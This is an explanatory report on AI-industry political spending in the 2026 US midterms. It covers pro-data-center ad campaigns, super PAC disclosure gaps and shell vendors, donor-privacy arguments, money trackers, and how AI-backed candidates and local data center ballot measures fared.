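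The announcement came 12 days after Axios revealed the Republican memo that urged AI companies to explain who benefits from data centers and who pays for them. Build American AI's campaign did much of what the memo had asked, but the group can hardly have raised $50 million in 12 days, so it had probably started preparing earlier. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, called the memo's request "tone deaf" in Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) and said that government should not tell companies how to market their products.

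It also launched a super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates who shared its agenda and oppose those who didn't. The group said it was focusing on issues rather than specific races for now, but the super PAC was running candidate ads by mid-October. Most or all of its $2.5 million seems to have gone to supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina, which was not one of the three states where the campaign began.

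### Was it a $50 million campaign?

The $50 million was the group's own figure for its cash on hand. *Let data reign* (Axios, 2026), published the same day as the announcement, described the group as ready to "unload a $50 million war chest" in defence of data centers. By 9 September, *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) described the group as already "spending tens of millions of dollars". *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) more cautiously reported a plan to spend millions, with no exact figure from the group.

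Build American AI had other uses for its cash, including its campaign for a national AI law and the 2027 state legislative sessions. If it spent, for example, $5 million on the data center campaign that autumn, the $50 million figure would overstate the campaign's spending tenfold.

The campaign's total cost by November is not public. Groups do not report issue ads like these to the FEC, and Build American AI's 2026 tax return is not due until 2027. Television stations' FCC filings and the public ad data from Meta and Google would allow a partial count, but nobody seems to have published one.

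AdImpact, an ad-tracking firm, could not name one overtly positive ad when Otterbein and Thompson asked, though it would be unlikely to miss a large television campaign in three states. Build American AI may have spent most of its money online or on organising, or AdImpact may have considered only ads about candidates.

In August, a few million dollars would have made Build American AI one of the largest advertisers on data centers. Sherrod Brown's Senate campaign led AdImpact's list with $2.4 million, and Believe in Wisconsin came second with $926,000. Even if Build American AI had spent its entire $50 million on advertising, the $173 million of almost entirely negative data center ads would have been more than three times as much.

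### What the ads and posts argued

Build American AI's announced message was that the country should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. According to Axios, the group was betting that voters would accept construction if the industry covered its own costs, brought in local tax revenue and gave communities a choice. The August Echelon Insights poll gave the group some reason for hope, since similar conditions won voters over.

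Most of Ecarma's examples of the group's ads argue for a national AI policy instead. One from August warned that when AI rules vary between states, "innovation grinds to a halt". Many of the ads asked people to sign a letter to Congress demanding a national AI plan that included investment in "grid capacity and chipmaking". The August warning was exaggerated, because states already had different AI rules and American companies were still releasing more capable models. It also fitted poorly with a campaign that was about to recommend the policies of three different states.

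A second ad used flag-waving imagery and the line "America must lead the AI race". Others attacked Wall Street elitism and promised "a more inclusive economy", with stock photos of young Black professionals. Ecarma sees these as separate appeals to conservatives and liberals. Neither appeal addresses whether a data center will raise residents' electricity bills.

The group dealt with data centers more directly in its social media posts. It began one post with "Data centers are not evil" and went on to say that they provide jobs and services. In another, it praised the people who build them and wrote, "Their jobs are not temporary."

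That last claim is misleading for most of the towns involved. Ecarma cites research showing that most of the direct jobs are temporary construction work and that even a large site typically needs fewer than 200 permanent staff. The pattern is similar in Virginia, which has the most experience with data centers. NOTUS's *‘The Battle Line Has Been Drawn’ Around Virginia’s Data Centers* cites a 2026 state study that credited the industry with 31,500 jobs, about 22,000 of them indirect. The remaining 9,500 come to roughly 30 for each of the more than 300 data centers in northern Virginia.

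The claim is more reasonable for electricians, who can have steady work for years by moving from site to site where companies keep building. A Virginia local of the electrical workers' union defends data centers for that reason. A town with a single project would still lose most of the jobs when construction ended.

Other posts blamed China for the opposition. In one, the group wrote that "China-aligned networks" had helped stall $23.6 billion of AI infrastructure in 14 states. Ecarma calls the report behind this claim dubious, because it blames protests by one fringe left-wing organisation in California. Several pro-AI groups had made similar claims to Congress, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), though people in the AI community conceded that China was not the only cause. Foreign accounts may well have amplified some protests, but that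 would not explain why so many people who had never attended one told pollsters they didn't want a data center nearby.

Build American AI told Bloomberg that the stakes were too high to let the "loudest and most extreme voices" decide the country's future, and that driving investment away would mean losing good jobs. Wilkins objected that opposition to data centers was very popular and hardly extreme, and the polls support this.

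### Do Colorado, Georgia and Texas agree?

Build American AI named three states as models for data center policy. It wanted companies to pay for what they consume and said new construction "must benefit communities first". The three states' policies conflict on a main question, whether data centers should get tax breaks.

Texas comes closest to the principle that companies should pay. The group said Abbott struck the right balance by demanding that companies cover their own infrastructure costs. But he also paused grid approvals, the kind of delay the industry was fighting elsewhere, and had promised to end the state's tax break for data centers, which is worth more than $1 billion a year according to PBS News.

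Georgia, by contrast, offers data centers generous tax exemptions. A legislator who wanted to follow the group's advice in 2027 would have to choose between Georgia's exemptions and Abbott's plan to end such exemptions.

On Colorado, Axios mentioned only that Polis had been bullish on data centers, which is more an attitude than a policy. The pauses in Denver and other Colorado counties gave communities the choice the group said it wanted them to have, while communities in Texas had none.

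The slogan that companies should pay their own way can apply to all three states because it does not address taxes. A company can pay for every power line it needs and still owe no sales tax on its servers. Naming both Georgia and Texas let the group avoid saying whether states should keep their sales tax exemptions.

The choice did have the political advantage of including a Democratic governor and two Republican states. That balance ended in November, when Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of both Georgia and Texas, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

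### The trade group's campaign in eight states

The Data Center Coalition started advertising earlier and in more places than Build American AI. Its members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to Tech Policy Press. It created Virginia Connects in 2024 and then added near-copies, such as Texas Connects and Connected Georgia, until there were eight. By early September, their ads in five states had nearly 54 million views on YouTube, Moore reported.

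All of them belong to one nonprofit, America Connects. The coalition's president, Josh Levi, confirmed this in Heatmap's *Inside the Data Center Lobby’s Quiet Ad Blitz*. The reporter had to dig for the connection because the state websites had no contact details and a proxy firm had registered their web addresses. Most of the videos looked AI-generated but weren't labeled as such.

The narrator of the Texas ad says data centers bring in billions in taxes, "money that can lower your bills", and use minimal water. These claims address residents' worries more directly than Build American AI's talk of an AI race. But the tax claim has the same weakness as Trump's, because Texas was giving data centers a large tax break.

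Levi told Heatmap that "silence breeds mistrust" and that the industry had to explain itself better. He would not say how much the campaign cost, but said money came from the data center "ecosystem generally". Reporters worked out some of the spending from tax returns and television stations' filings. The figures for the coalition itself and for North Carolina come from Royal Examiner's *Pro-Data Center Industry Group Behind Ad Campaign*, a copy of a July story by the Oregon Capital Chronicle.

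| Group | Known spending | Period | Paid for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Coalition | Over $250,000 | 2024 | Advertising | Royal Examiner |
| Virginia Connects | At least $708,000 | From 9 June 2026, including $243,000 booked for October and November | Television | NOTUS |
| Virginia Connects | At least $19,000 | From late May 2026 | Facebook ads | NOTUS |
| North Carolina Connects | Nearly $370,000 | About a month, to late July 2026 | More than 740 television ads | Royal Examiner |

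Virginia Connects had also advertised before that summer. A Grist report, excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Tech Industry Spends Millions To Repair Data Centers' Image Problem*, described its ads around Christmas and put its spending at $700,000 or more. If that sum is separate from the later one, as the dates suggest, the group spent at least $1.4 million in one state. The coalition's total operating revenue in 2024 was about $4.6 million, so the campaign had probably brought in new money.

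The Virginia ads ran during a fight over a sales tax exemption that had saved data centers $1.9 billion the year before. Legislators kept the exemption but introduced the country's first statewide tax on data centers' energy use. The state can keep up to $600 million a year from the tax, so the industry still got most of what it wanted. Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed ending the exemption early because she feared lawsuits and a bad signal to business, and her opposition may have mattered more than the ads.

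In Oregon, the coalition registered its local group on the day the state House voted to pause a data center tax break for a year. Responding to the ads' promise on costs, Juan Carlos Ordóñez of the Oregon Center for Public Policy, a left-leaning nonprofit, said that companies committed to paying their way would not take hundreds of millions of dollars in property tax breaks each year. In Hillsboro, the largest data centers were getting an average of $294,000 in such breaks per full-time employee. Levi said the campaign was meant to explain the industry to the public, but the group's spokespersons declined to say who funded the ads.

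That autumn, OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese investor SoftBank formed another group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, whose first task was to stop states from blocking data centers, according to Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*. OpenAI had kept its distance from Leading the Future, but it openly put its name to this lobbying group.

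### Did the ads change anyone's mind?

There is no good evidence that the ads worked. Build American AI has not published any test of them, and no known poll asked the same question in Kansas, Ohio or Wisconsin before and after the campaign. National polls in October and November still found half or more of the public opposed to a local data center. Those polls asked different questions from the August ones, so they can't show whether opposition had risen or fallen since then, and a campaign in three states would barely have moved a national figure.

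Virginia is a more useful case because the industry had advertised there since 2024. In a 2026 Washington Post and Schar School poll, 35 percent of respondents said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community, and NOTUS reported that the state's voters had quickly soured on the industry. Opinion might have fallen further without the ads, but residents could judge the industry by the state's more than 300 data centers as well as by 30-second videos.

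The election results in the first three states are a poor test of the campaign, because Republicans were losing across the country that night, including in places where Build American AI had not advertised. Jon Husted lost his Senate seat in Ohio. Bryan Steil and Derrick Van Orden, two Wisconsin congressmen whom Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) had rated as friendly to AI, also lost their seats.

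## What could voters find out about who was paying?

In October 2026 a voter could take a few minutes to trace most ads from Leading the Future's super PACs to a handful of named donors. Ads from the rival Public First network were harder to trace because most of its money passed through a nonprofit. A voter who looked up an issue ad from a nonprofit usually found only the nonprofit's own name.

### From an ad to a donor

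Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, ran an online ad in Utah praising House candidate Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites it as one of several ads that never mention AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat.

Suppose that a voter in Utah sees the ad on 10 October. It names Think Big as the sponsor, and the FEC's website shows that Think Big has received $20 million from Leading the Future. One more search shows that Leading the Future's donors include Andreessen Horowitz, its two founders and the Brockmans. They had all given by February, so the voter doesn't have to wait for another report. But nothing in the ad suggests that an AI group paid for it, so few viewers would have a reason to look.

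The same search reveals less in Texas, where Jobs and Democracy PAC ran an ad for Colin Allred, a Democrat. According to Koltai, that super PAC had received $15.4 million from the nonprofit Public First Action and $4 million from Public First PAC. Public First PAC names its donors, several of whom work at Anthropic. Public First Action does not have to, so for about four fifths of this money the search stops at the nonprofit.

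Suppose a voter in Ohio sees an ad from the nonprofit Build American AI about the jobs that data centers bring. The FEC has no report of such an ad, and the public copy of the group's tax return, due in 2027, will leave out the donors' names. The voter could still identify one donor, Leading the Future, because it had to report the $500,000 it gave the nonprofit in 2025.

Sometimes voters may not even see the sponsor's name. WIRED reported in May that Build American AI was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026), a critic's summary of that report, says the TikTok and Instagram posts did not disclose the payments and that some of the influencers had left-leaning audiences. *The Influence Machine* describes a supposed news site with an "AI interviewer" that emailed people under fake bylines, and links the site to consulting firms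 connected to Leading the Future's network. Those links do not prove that the network paid for the site, and campaign filings are unlikely to show whether it did.

### The Delaware companies

Super PACs must also report the name and address of anyone they pay more than $200 in a calendar year, along with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. In June, Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, spent $220,617 on ads and text messages about Kevin Hern, a Senate candidate in Oklahoma. It reported the spending a day after the ads and messages went out. The only payee on the form is Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, whose address is a numbered box in Reno, Nevada.

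Campaign Legal Center (2026) had already complained to the FEC on 5 May about this company and a similar one. It alleged that American Mission and Think Big were using the two companies to conceal which firms made their ads, ran their polls and advised them.

| | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | Lantern Production Consultants LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by | American Mission | Think Big |
| Registered in Delaware | 30 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
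| Reported address | Mail center in Reno, Nevada | Rented mailbox in Sparks, Nevada |
| Share of the super PAC's spending, to April 2026 | At least 94% | 97% |
| Payments to April 2026 | $4.2 million | $6.5 million |
| Payments to late October 2026 | $17.4 million | $21.3 million |

The October figures come from The Intercept, which found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. Payments to the two companies had more than tripled since the complaint. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis.

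The arrangement does not hide the super PACs' donors, but voters could still learn something from the names of the PACs' vendors. In May an unknown group called the Center for Democratic Priorities bought $5 million of television ads in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary. According to The Intercept's *We Tracked the Front Groups Fueling the 2026 Midterms* (2026), online researchers found that it used the same consulting firm as a super PAC affiliated with AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. Suspicion then fell on AIPAC. Vendors' names can also reveal that a candidate and a super PAC share a consultant, which may be a sign of illegal coordination.

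Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that some vendors may want to stay hidden to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation. Most consultants also work for only one party, and politicians may object if a consultant joins a group that helps both. These are guesses, because the center does not know who the vendors are.

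#### Is it illegal?

A committee does not normally have to list its vendors' subcontractors. The FEC said so in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, because the vendor was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients.

The commission has since acted against campaigns that used a vendor to hide whom they were paying. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, admitted using his media firm to pay a phone-bank company in order to hide that company's connection to the white supremacist David Duke. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign paid an Iowa state senator through a consulting company whose only principal held a post in the campaign.

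The center's best evidence is that it found no federal committee other than American Mission that had paid Summit Ridge, and none other than Think Big that had paid Lantern. Summit Ridge's only other known client was Leading the Future's Florida committee. It is also unusual for a new company without a website to provide polling, direct mail, television ads and several kinds of consulting.

The evidence on who controls the companies is weaker. Both were registered on the same date, which suggests that the same people set them up, but the center could not name an owner or employee of either. It had more evidence in a separate complaint about a super PAC called Lead Left, whose treasurer had incorporated one of the companies the PAC paid.

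The commissioners have also disagreed about the rule. In 2022 three of them voted to dismiss a similar complaint, partly because they thought a committee had to name subcontractors only when the vendor just passed the money on. The center calls that reading legally flawed and was still challenging the dismissal in court when it filed the AI complaint. Under the three commissioners' reading, the case depends on what the two companies do. Think Big has a reasonable defence if Lantern chooses and supervises the pollsters and ad makers, as a general contractor would, but the allegation is strong even under that reading if Lantern only forwards their invoices.

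Leading the Future told WIRED that its tactics are legal, and it did not respond to The Intercept. Tech Oversight Project (2026) accuses the parent super PAC of hiding its own consultants in the same way, through Prusik Partners LLC, which the complaint does not cover.

The FEC still had too few members to rule on any of this. Both remaining commissioners were Democrats, and on 1 December a Senate committee voted to send two Republican nominees to the full Senate, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. If the Senate confirms them, all four members will have to agree before the FEC can investigate. Agreement is far from certain, because the three commissioners who took the narrower view in 2022 were also Republicans. The complaint is also one of more than 300 waiting cases, nearly a third of which are approaching the five-year legal time limit.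 For the earliest payments in this case, that limit runs out in late 2030.

### What the nonprofits kept private

Public First Action had given its network's three super PACs $24.3 million by the election, according to Koltai's figures. PaidForPolitics reports that the network spent $26.8 million on candidates, so donors the nonprofit does not name may have paid for most of the network's campaign ads.

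Anthropic gave its $40 million on the condition that none of it pay for these ads. The company announced its two gifts and the condition, although the law did not require it to. Voters could therefore identify the network's biggest known donor, but not who had paid for a particular ad. They also had to trust that the condition was met, because a nonprofit's public tax return does not show how each donor's money was spent.

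Leading the Future was more open about its super PACs' donors, but not about Build American AI's. The nonprofit said in August that it had about $50 million on hand, more than the $37.3 million the network's super PACs spent on candidates in the whole campaign. If that figure is right, the public could see the donors behind only the smaller part of the operation. Innovation Council Action, the group of Trump's allies, has not named its donors either.

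### The Campaign Legal Center's case for reform

The Campaign Legal Center's case study of 29 September treats secrecy as one part of a larger problem. It argues that industries spend most heavily on politics when governments are about to write rules for them, as oil and drug companies have done for decades. AI has reached that point, and its investors could gain or lose a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, and the American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025.

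The center says the industry began with Trump, giving millions of dollars to his inaugural committee after the 2024 election, and turned to Congress once that had worked. It concludes that companies that dominate the discussion of their own regulation tend to get the policies they paid for, while the public's concerns come second.

The donations and the companies' stakes are well documented, but it is harder to show that the money influenced policy. Preemption is an awkward example for the center to use because Congress had twice declined to pass it.

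It proposes three kinds of reform:

- Stronger disclosure rules would make it easier to follow money to its source. They could take the voter in Texas past Public First Action to the people who funded it.
- Tighter and better-enforced rules on coordination would keep outside spending separate from campaigns.
- Overturning the legal framework that permits unlimited spending would go furthest, but it would take a new Supreme Court ruling or a constitutional amendment.

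Congress could pass the disclosure rules on its own. The Brennan Center notes that the Supreme Court upheld disclosure by eight votes to one in *Citizens United*. The Center supports the DISCLOSE Act and the Honest Ads Act, which would make all groups that spend on federal campaigns name their major donors and would extend campaign-finance rules to online ads. Depending on how the law defined campaign spending, Build American AI might still not have to name the donors behind ads that promoted data centers without mentioning a candidate.

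### The case for donor privacy

The classic argument for keeping supporters' names private comes from the civil rights movement. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership lists. Members whose names were revealed earlier had lost their jobs and faced violence. The Court reasoned that people are not free to associate if joining a group exposes them to retaliation. In 2021 it applied similar reasoning to strike down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential.

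Some donors in the AI dispute have reason to worry about being named. A Google engineer who gives to Public First may be helping to pay for a campaign to regulate Google, and donors on the other side have seen activists organise a boycott of ChatGPT. Disclosure can also mislead, because a list of donors would link someone who gave to a nonprofit for its research to an ad it later ran against a senator, even if that person did not support the ad. Defenders of anonymous speech add that voters should judge an argument on its merits, whoever paid to spread it.

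These arguments are much stronger for people who give small sums and have little power than for a company or billionaire giving $20 million to influence an election. The Court has treated election spending differently from membership lists, and it has allowed for exemptions where donors can show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals. Justice Clarence Thomas, who cast the lone vote against disclosure in 2010, thought these exemptions protected donors too little, citing harassment of donors to a California campaign against same-sex marriage.

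A high reporting threshold would address much of the concern. Molly White built a website to expose the industry's donors, but even she withholds the names of ordinary employees, which the FEC publishes. She says in Tech Influence Watch's *Frequently asked questions* that she does not want to draw attention to people who make small contributions.

### Websites that track the money

White's site and several others save voters the work of searching FEC filings. The advocacy group Demand Progress launched AI Money Watch on 10 June, 13 days before the New York primary. According to Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026), the site shows which candidates Leading the Future has endorsed, supported or attacked, and how much Leading the Future has spent.

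The site does not cover the Public First network. The American Prospect reports that Demand Progress left it out because resources were limited and Anthropic seemed "somewhat less evil". A Manhattan voter who relied on the site would have missed about two thirds of what the two networks spent on Alex Bores's race. The term "dark money" in the announcement's title is misleading, because the site uses public filings from a super PAC that names its donors. Demand Progress is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that generally does not have to name its donors publicly.

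Tech Influence Watch covers both AI networks and the crypto industry, so it can reveal connections that a single ad would not. White's *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* reported 15 races in which both industries were spending as of early June. American Mission and the crypto super PAC Defend American Jobs had both spent in seven races and backed the same candidate in each. In one Illinois district, AI money supported a candidate while crypto money attacked an opponent, and voters who saw both ads had little reason to connect them.

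The news outlet Transformer runs a third site. It updates every six hours and also follows transfers between committees and donations by AI companies' employees, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*.

All three depend on the FEC's data and share its gaps. They miss most of Meta's money because it went to state races, and White says reconciling 50 state systems is more than she can manage alone. They cannot show Build American AI's issue ads or the people who funded Public First Action. Committees also report spending sooner than donations, so a committee can seem to have spent more than it raised.

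The trackers also have to decide whose money counts as a company's. A chart in White's launch post attributes $37.6 million to OpenAI, which is almost exactly what its president, Greg Brockman, had given in his own name to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc.

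## What happened in the general election?

AI super PACs spent much less on the general election than on the primaries and put most of the money behind candidates who were already likely to win. Leading the Future spent heavily on one close race, backing the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. On the same day, voters in ten states rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But Republicans lost across the country, so a candidate's defeat is weak evidence that AI money hurt the campaign.

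### A small autumn campaign

The two main networks had spent $8.5 million on general-election races by late October, about a sixth of what they spent on the primaries, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Advertising in House and Senate races had passed $4 billion by then, so the networks were a very small part of the autumn campaign.

They also stayed out of most close races. Sledge combined FEC filings with independent race ratings and found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. If that figure covers the two networks' spending since the start of the primaries, those races received about $3 million.

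On 25 September, Leading the Future endorsed four House Democrats: Emilia Sykes of Ohio, Steven Horsford of Nevada, Joe Morelle of New York and Greg Stanton of Arizona. Republicans had fought hard for Sykes's and Horsford's seats in recent elections, while Morelle's district around Rochester is safely Democratic. By PaidForPolitics' count, the network spent $923,000 on Morelle and $592,000 on Stanton over the whole campaign. Neither Sykes nor Horsford was among the 20 candidates it spent the most on.

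More than 170 Democratic organisers and staff signed a letter urging party leaders to refuse the AI industry's money. The super PAC's money paid for ads and did not go to candidates, so leaders could only ask candidates to disown the ads or ask the super PAC to stay away. Candidates who said nothing still risked annoying the people who knock on doors for the party.

### Why did Leading the Future hold back?

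The network had the money to do more. In July, when its parent super PAC had about $31 million, Axios suggested that the biggest spending might be still to come. The network then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Those figures come from WIRED's analysis, *The biggest pro-AI super PAC network didn't really impact the midterms*, as reported by Stan.

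Many observers thought the network feared a backlash. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A month before the vote, Dayen (2026) wrote in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that even the industry's richest donors were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. Sledge also noticed candidates competing to appear more supportive of AI safety, which would make an AI investor's endorsement awkward.

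After protests from OpenAI's own staff, Greg Brockman decided not to give a second $25 million. His decision is therefore better evidence of trouble inside the company than of the same fear about voters, though it is sometimes taken as a sign of that fear.

The network's spending in October is also hard to explain if it feared voters. Its new super PAC, Building the Future, spent $2.5 million in the last weeks of the campaign, apparently almost all of it on Graham, whose opponent was already mocking her over data centers. If the network had been convinced that its support hurt candidates, it would have stayed out of her race.

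The network may have preferred sure winners, as it had in the primaries. Candidates in safe seats need little help after the primary, so a group that backs them will spend most of its money before the autumn. Sledge told The Intercept that the aim might be to gain "a few friends in Congress", since a handful of members can sometimes stop a regulation even if they cannot pass a law.

Close races have another drawback for a group that wants votes from both parties. Helping a candidate win a close race could decide which party controls the House, and the losing party would have a reason to resent the group. The White House already resented the group's help for Democrats.

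The super PAC may also have wanted to save money. It had received no large gift since February and could no longer count on the Brockmans. Fairshake had shown that a threat to spend against politicians in the next election is credible only if the group has money in the bank.

The network's preference for safe seats best explains where it spent its money. It probably left much of the rest unspent because new donations were scarce. Public hostility may well have made donors more cautious, but there is no direct evidence that it changed which races the network chose.

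### "Data Center Darline"

Graham joined the Senate in July 2026, filling the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. South Carolina is normally safe for Republicans. At a debate in August she said, "We need to build data centers," when many others in her party were backing away from the subject.

Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, a doctor, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". According to Rouhandeh, Andrews often repeated the phrase in her speeches and built a website around it, DataCenterDarline.com. Government That Works PAC, a group that supports Democratic Senate campaigns, used the nickname in an ad whose narrator claimed that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign" so that they would face no regulations.

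The ad had a factual basis but exaggerated. The super PACs could not legally give money to Graham's campaign, and the network said it wanted national rules rather than none. But Building the Future existed to help candidates who favoured data centers, so the ad was right about the interest behind much of the money.

Stan reported that the two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham. Other published totals range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, perhaps because reporters used filings from different dates. The PACs spent part of the money supporting her in a primary runoff. By the end of October, pro-industry groups had already spent more than three times as much on her as on any other candidate they supported.

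A New York Times and Siena poll published on 28 October showed the candidates tied at 48 percent. President Trump appeared with Graham at a rally in Rock Hill the next day, but Andrews won the election.

The money could have affected the result in at least two ways, though nobody has measured either effect. It paid for ads that may have won Graham votes, and it let Andrews argue that the industry had bought Graham. Graham's remark at the debate would probably have earned her the nickname anyway, so the money mainly added the suggestion of corruption to the attack.

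Late money also tends to go to candidates in trouble. Building the Future began its ads in mid-October, when a Republican in South Carolina would not normally have needed help. If a super PAC spends mostly on struggling candidates, many of them will lose even if every ad gains them votes.

In a statement to Rouhandeh, Andrews said people wanted a senator who would lower costs, end the war, fix health care and stand up to "data centers and special interests".

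### Montana, Arizona and North Carolina

The network ended up in a close contest in Montana, where it had backed Aaron Flint for a seat that seemed safe. In April it pledged $1.5 million to support three Republicans in primaries: Flint, Jim Kingston in Georgia and Chris McGowan in Iowa. Fox News described all three districts as reliably Republican, and Trump had already endorsed Flint.

American Mission eventually spent $590,428 on Flint and about $960,000 on Kingston. Those two sums alone slightly exceed the whole pledge, so the group probably spent much of the Flint money in the primary. Flint's race was still too close to call on the morning after the general election. So was the race in Arizona's 1st District, where American Mission had spent $616,000 supporting the Republican Jay Feely.

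In North Carolina's 1st District, the Leading the Future network spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. It seems not to have supported her in the general election, since *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists no further help from the network. Guardrails Alliance, which supports stricter AI rules, spent $612,000 against her during the general election, and the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, won.

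Guardrails Alliance did what the larger networks mostly avoided, spending a substantial sum against a candidate in a contested seat.

### How did the backed candidates do?

According to Fortune's tally of the closest races on 4 November, reported by Stan, most Republicans with support from either side of the AI industry lost. The races White describes show the same pattern. In four of them, a conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future spent a total of about $2 million.

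| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's super PACs: $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1m for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) won |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Troy Jackson (D) won |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Josh Turek (D) won |
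| Kansas, Senate | AI groups, including Alliance for a Better Future: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Adam Hamilton (D) won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) won |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (D) won |
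| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Rutinel won |

AI groups supported eight Republicans in these races, and seven of them lost. The losers included candidates backed by groups that wanted light rules and candidates backed by groups that wanted strict ones. Marques, the candidate in the table on whom Public First spent the most, lost in a district that had been redrawn to favour Republicans. Groups also spent against a Republican in North Carolina and another in Colorado, and both lost.

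Only one ad described in White's account of these races was openly about AI. Alliance for a Better Future ran the ad in Kansas, praising AI and warning that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Marshall lost even though Kansas had been a Republican state, but so little money was spent on the ad that his defeat is a poor test of its message.

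#### Winning by dollars

The networks did better in safe seats, which raised their overall success rates. PaidForPolitics found that, in the races called by about 11 November, 69 percent of the pro-industry side's general-election spending had backed winners, compared with 77 percent for the Public First network.

The 69 percent figure overstates Leading the Future's success because the site leaves out Building the Future. It covers $6.8 million of spending, of which about $4.7 million backed winners. Adding the $2.5 million that Building the Future spent supporting Graham brings the total to $9.3 million, close to WIRED's estimate of $10 million, and lowers the winning share to about half. Public First's 77 percent covers only $1.1 million, so one more race could have changed it substantially.

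Counting races instead of dollars makes a group look even more successful, as it did in the primaries. Fairshake's spokesman told a newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. According to White, they won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and the network spent about half of its money backing losers.

In White's first count, the crypto and AI industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But $64 million of the losing money was crypto's spending in Ohio. Without it, most of the two industries' money in competitive races would have been on the winning side, so the $74.7 million doesn't measure how the AI super PACs performed.

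### Did AI money hurt the candidates it supported?

Some critics think Big Tech's spending backfired. An In These Times opinion piece from 16 November is titled *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. But a candidate's defeat alone doesn't show that the money backfired, because the candidate might have done no better without it.

Republicans also lost races in which AI super PACs played no visible part. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico beat Ken Paxton for the Senate. White lists $1.4 million of crypto money in that race and none from AI groups. Governor Greg Abbott lost too, although he had turned against the data center companies over the summer. His defeat suggests that hostility to AI was not the main reason Republicans lost, unless voters thought he had changed his position too late.

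The other explanation for the results is a strong national swing to the Democrats, which accounts for Graham's loss, the losses of Public First's Republicans, and Figures's victory in a redrawn district. AI money may still have had a smaller effect, particularly in South Carolina, where the final polls were tied and a shift of one or two points could have decided the race.

A fairer test would compare Graham's share of the vote with that of other Republicans on the same South Carolina ballot, who faced the same national mood without her AI backing. If she ran several points behind them, something about her race probably lost her votes. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the money from the effects of her support for data centers or her lack of experience.

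Chow claims that voters' anger over data centers helped Democrats win. This is more plausible than a backlash against the super PACs' money, because far more people saw ads about data centers than knew who was funding a candidate. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted after making data centers the main issue of his campaign.

AI-sceptic groups also spent more against Husted than against any other candidate, according to Rouhandeh. By late October they had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. The Public First network spent only $1.4 million against candidates, so smaller groups must have paid for most of the attacks. Sledge's finding that AI super PACs avoided contested races therefore probably applies only to the two big networks.

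These attacks make it even harder to work out why Husted lost. He had a record of welcoming data centers to Ohio, and he faced a national swing against his party, a well-known opponent and AI-sceptic super PACs. But crypto groups spent heavily to help him.

### Forty of 41 ballot measures

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and sided against data centers in all but one, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

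The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney (2026) reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that the other measures were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, Ohio and Wisconsin.

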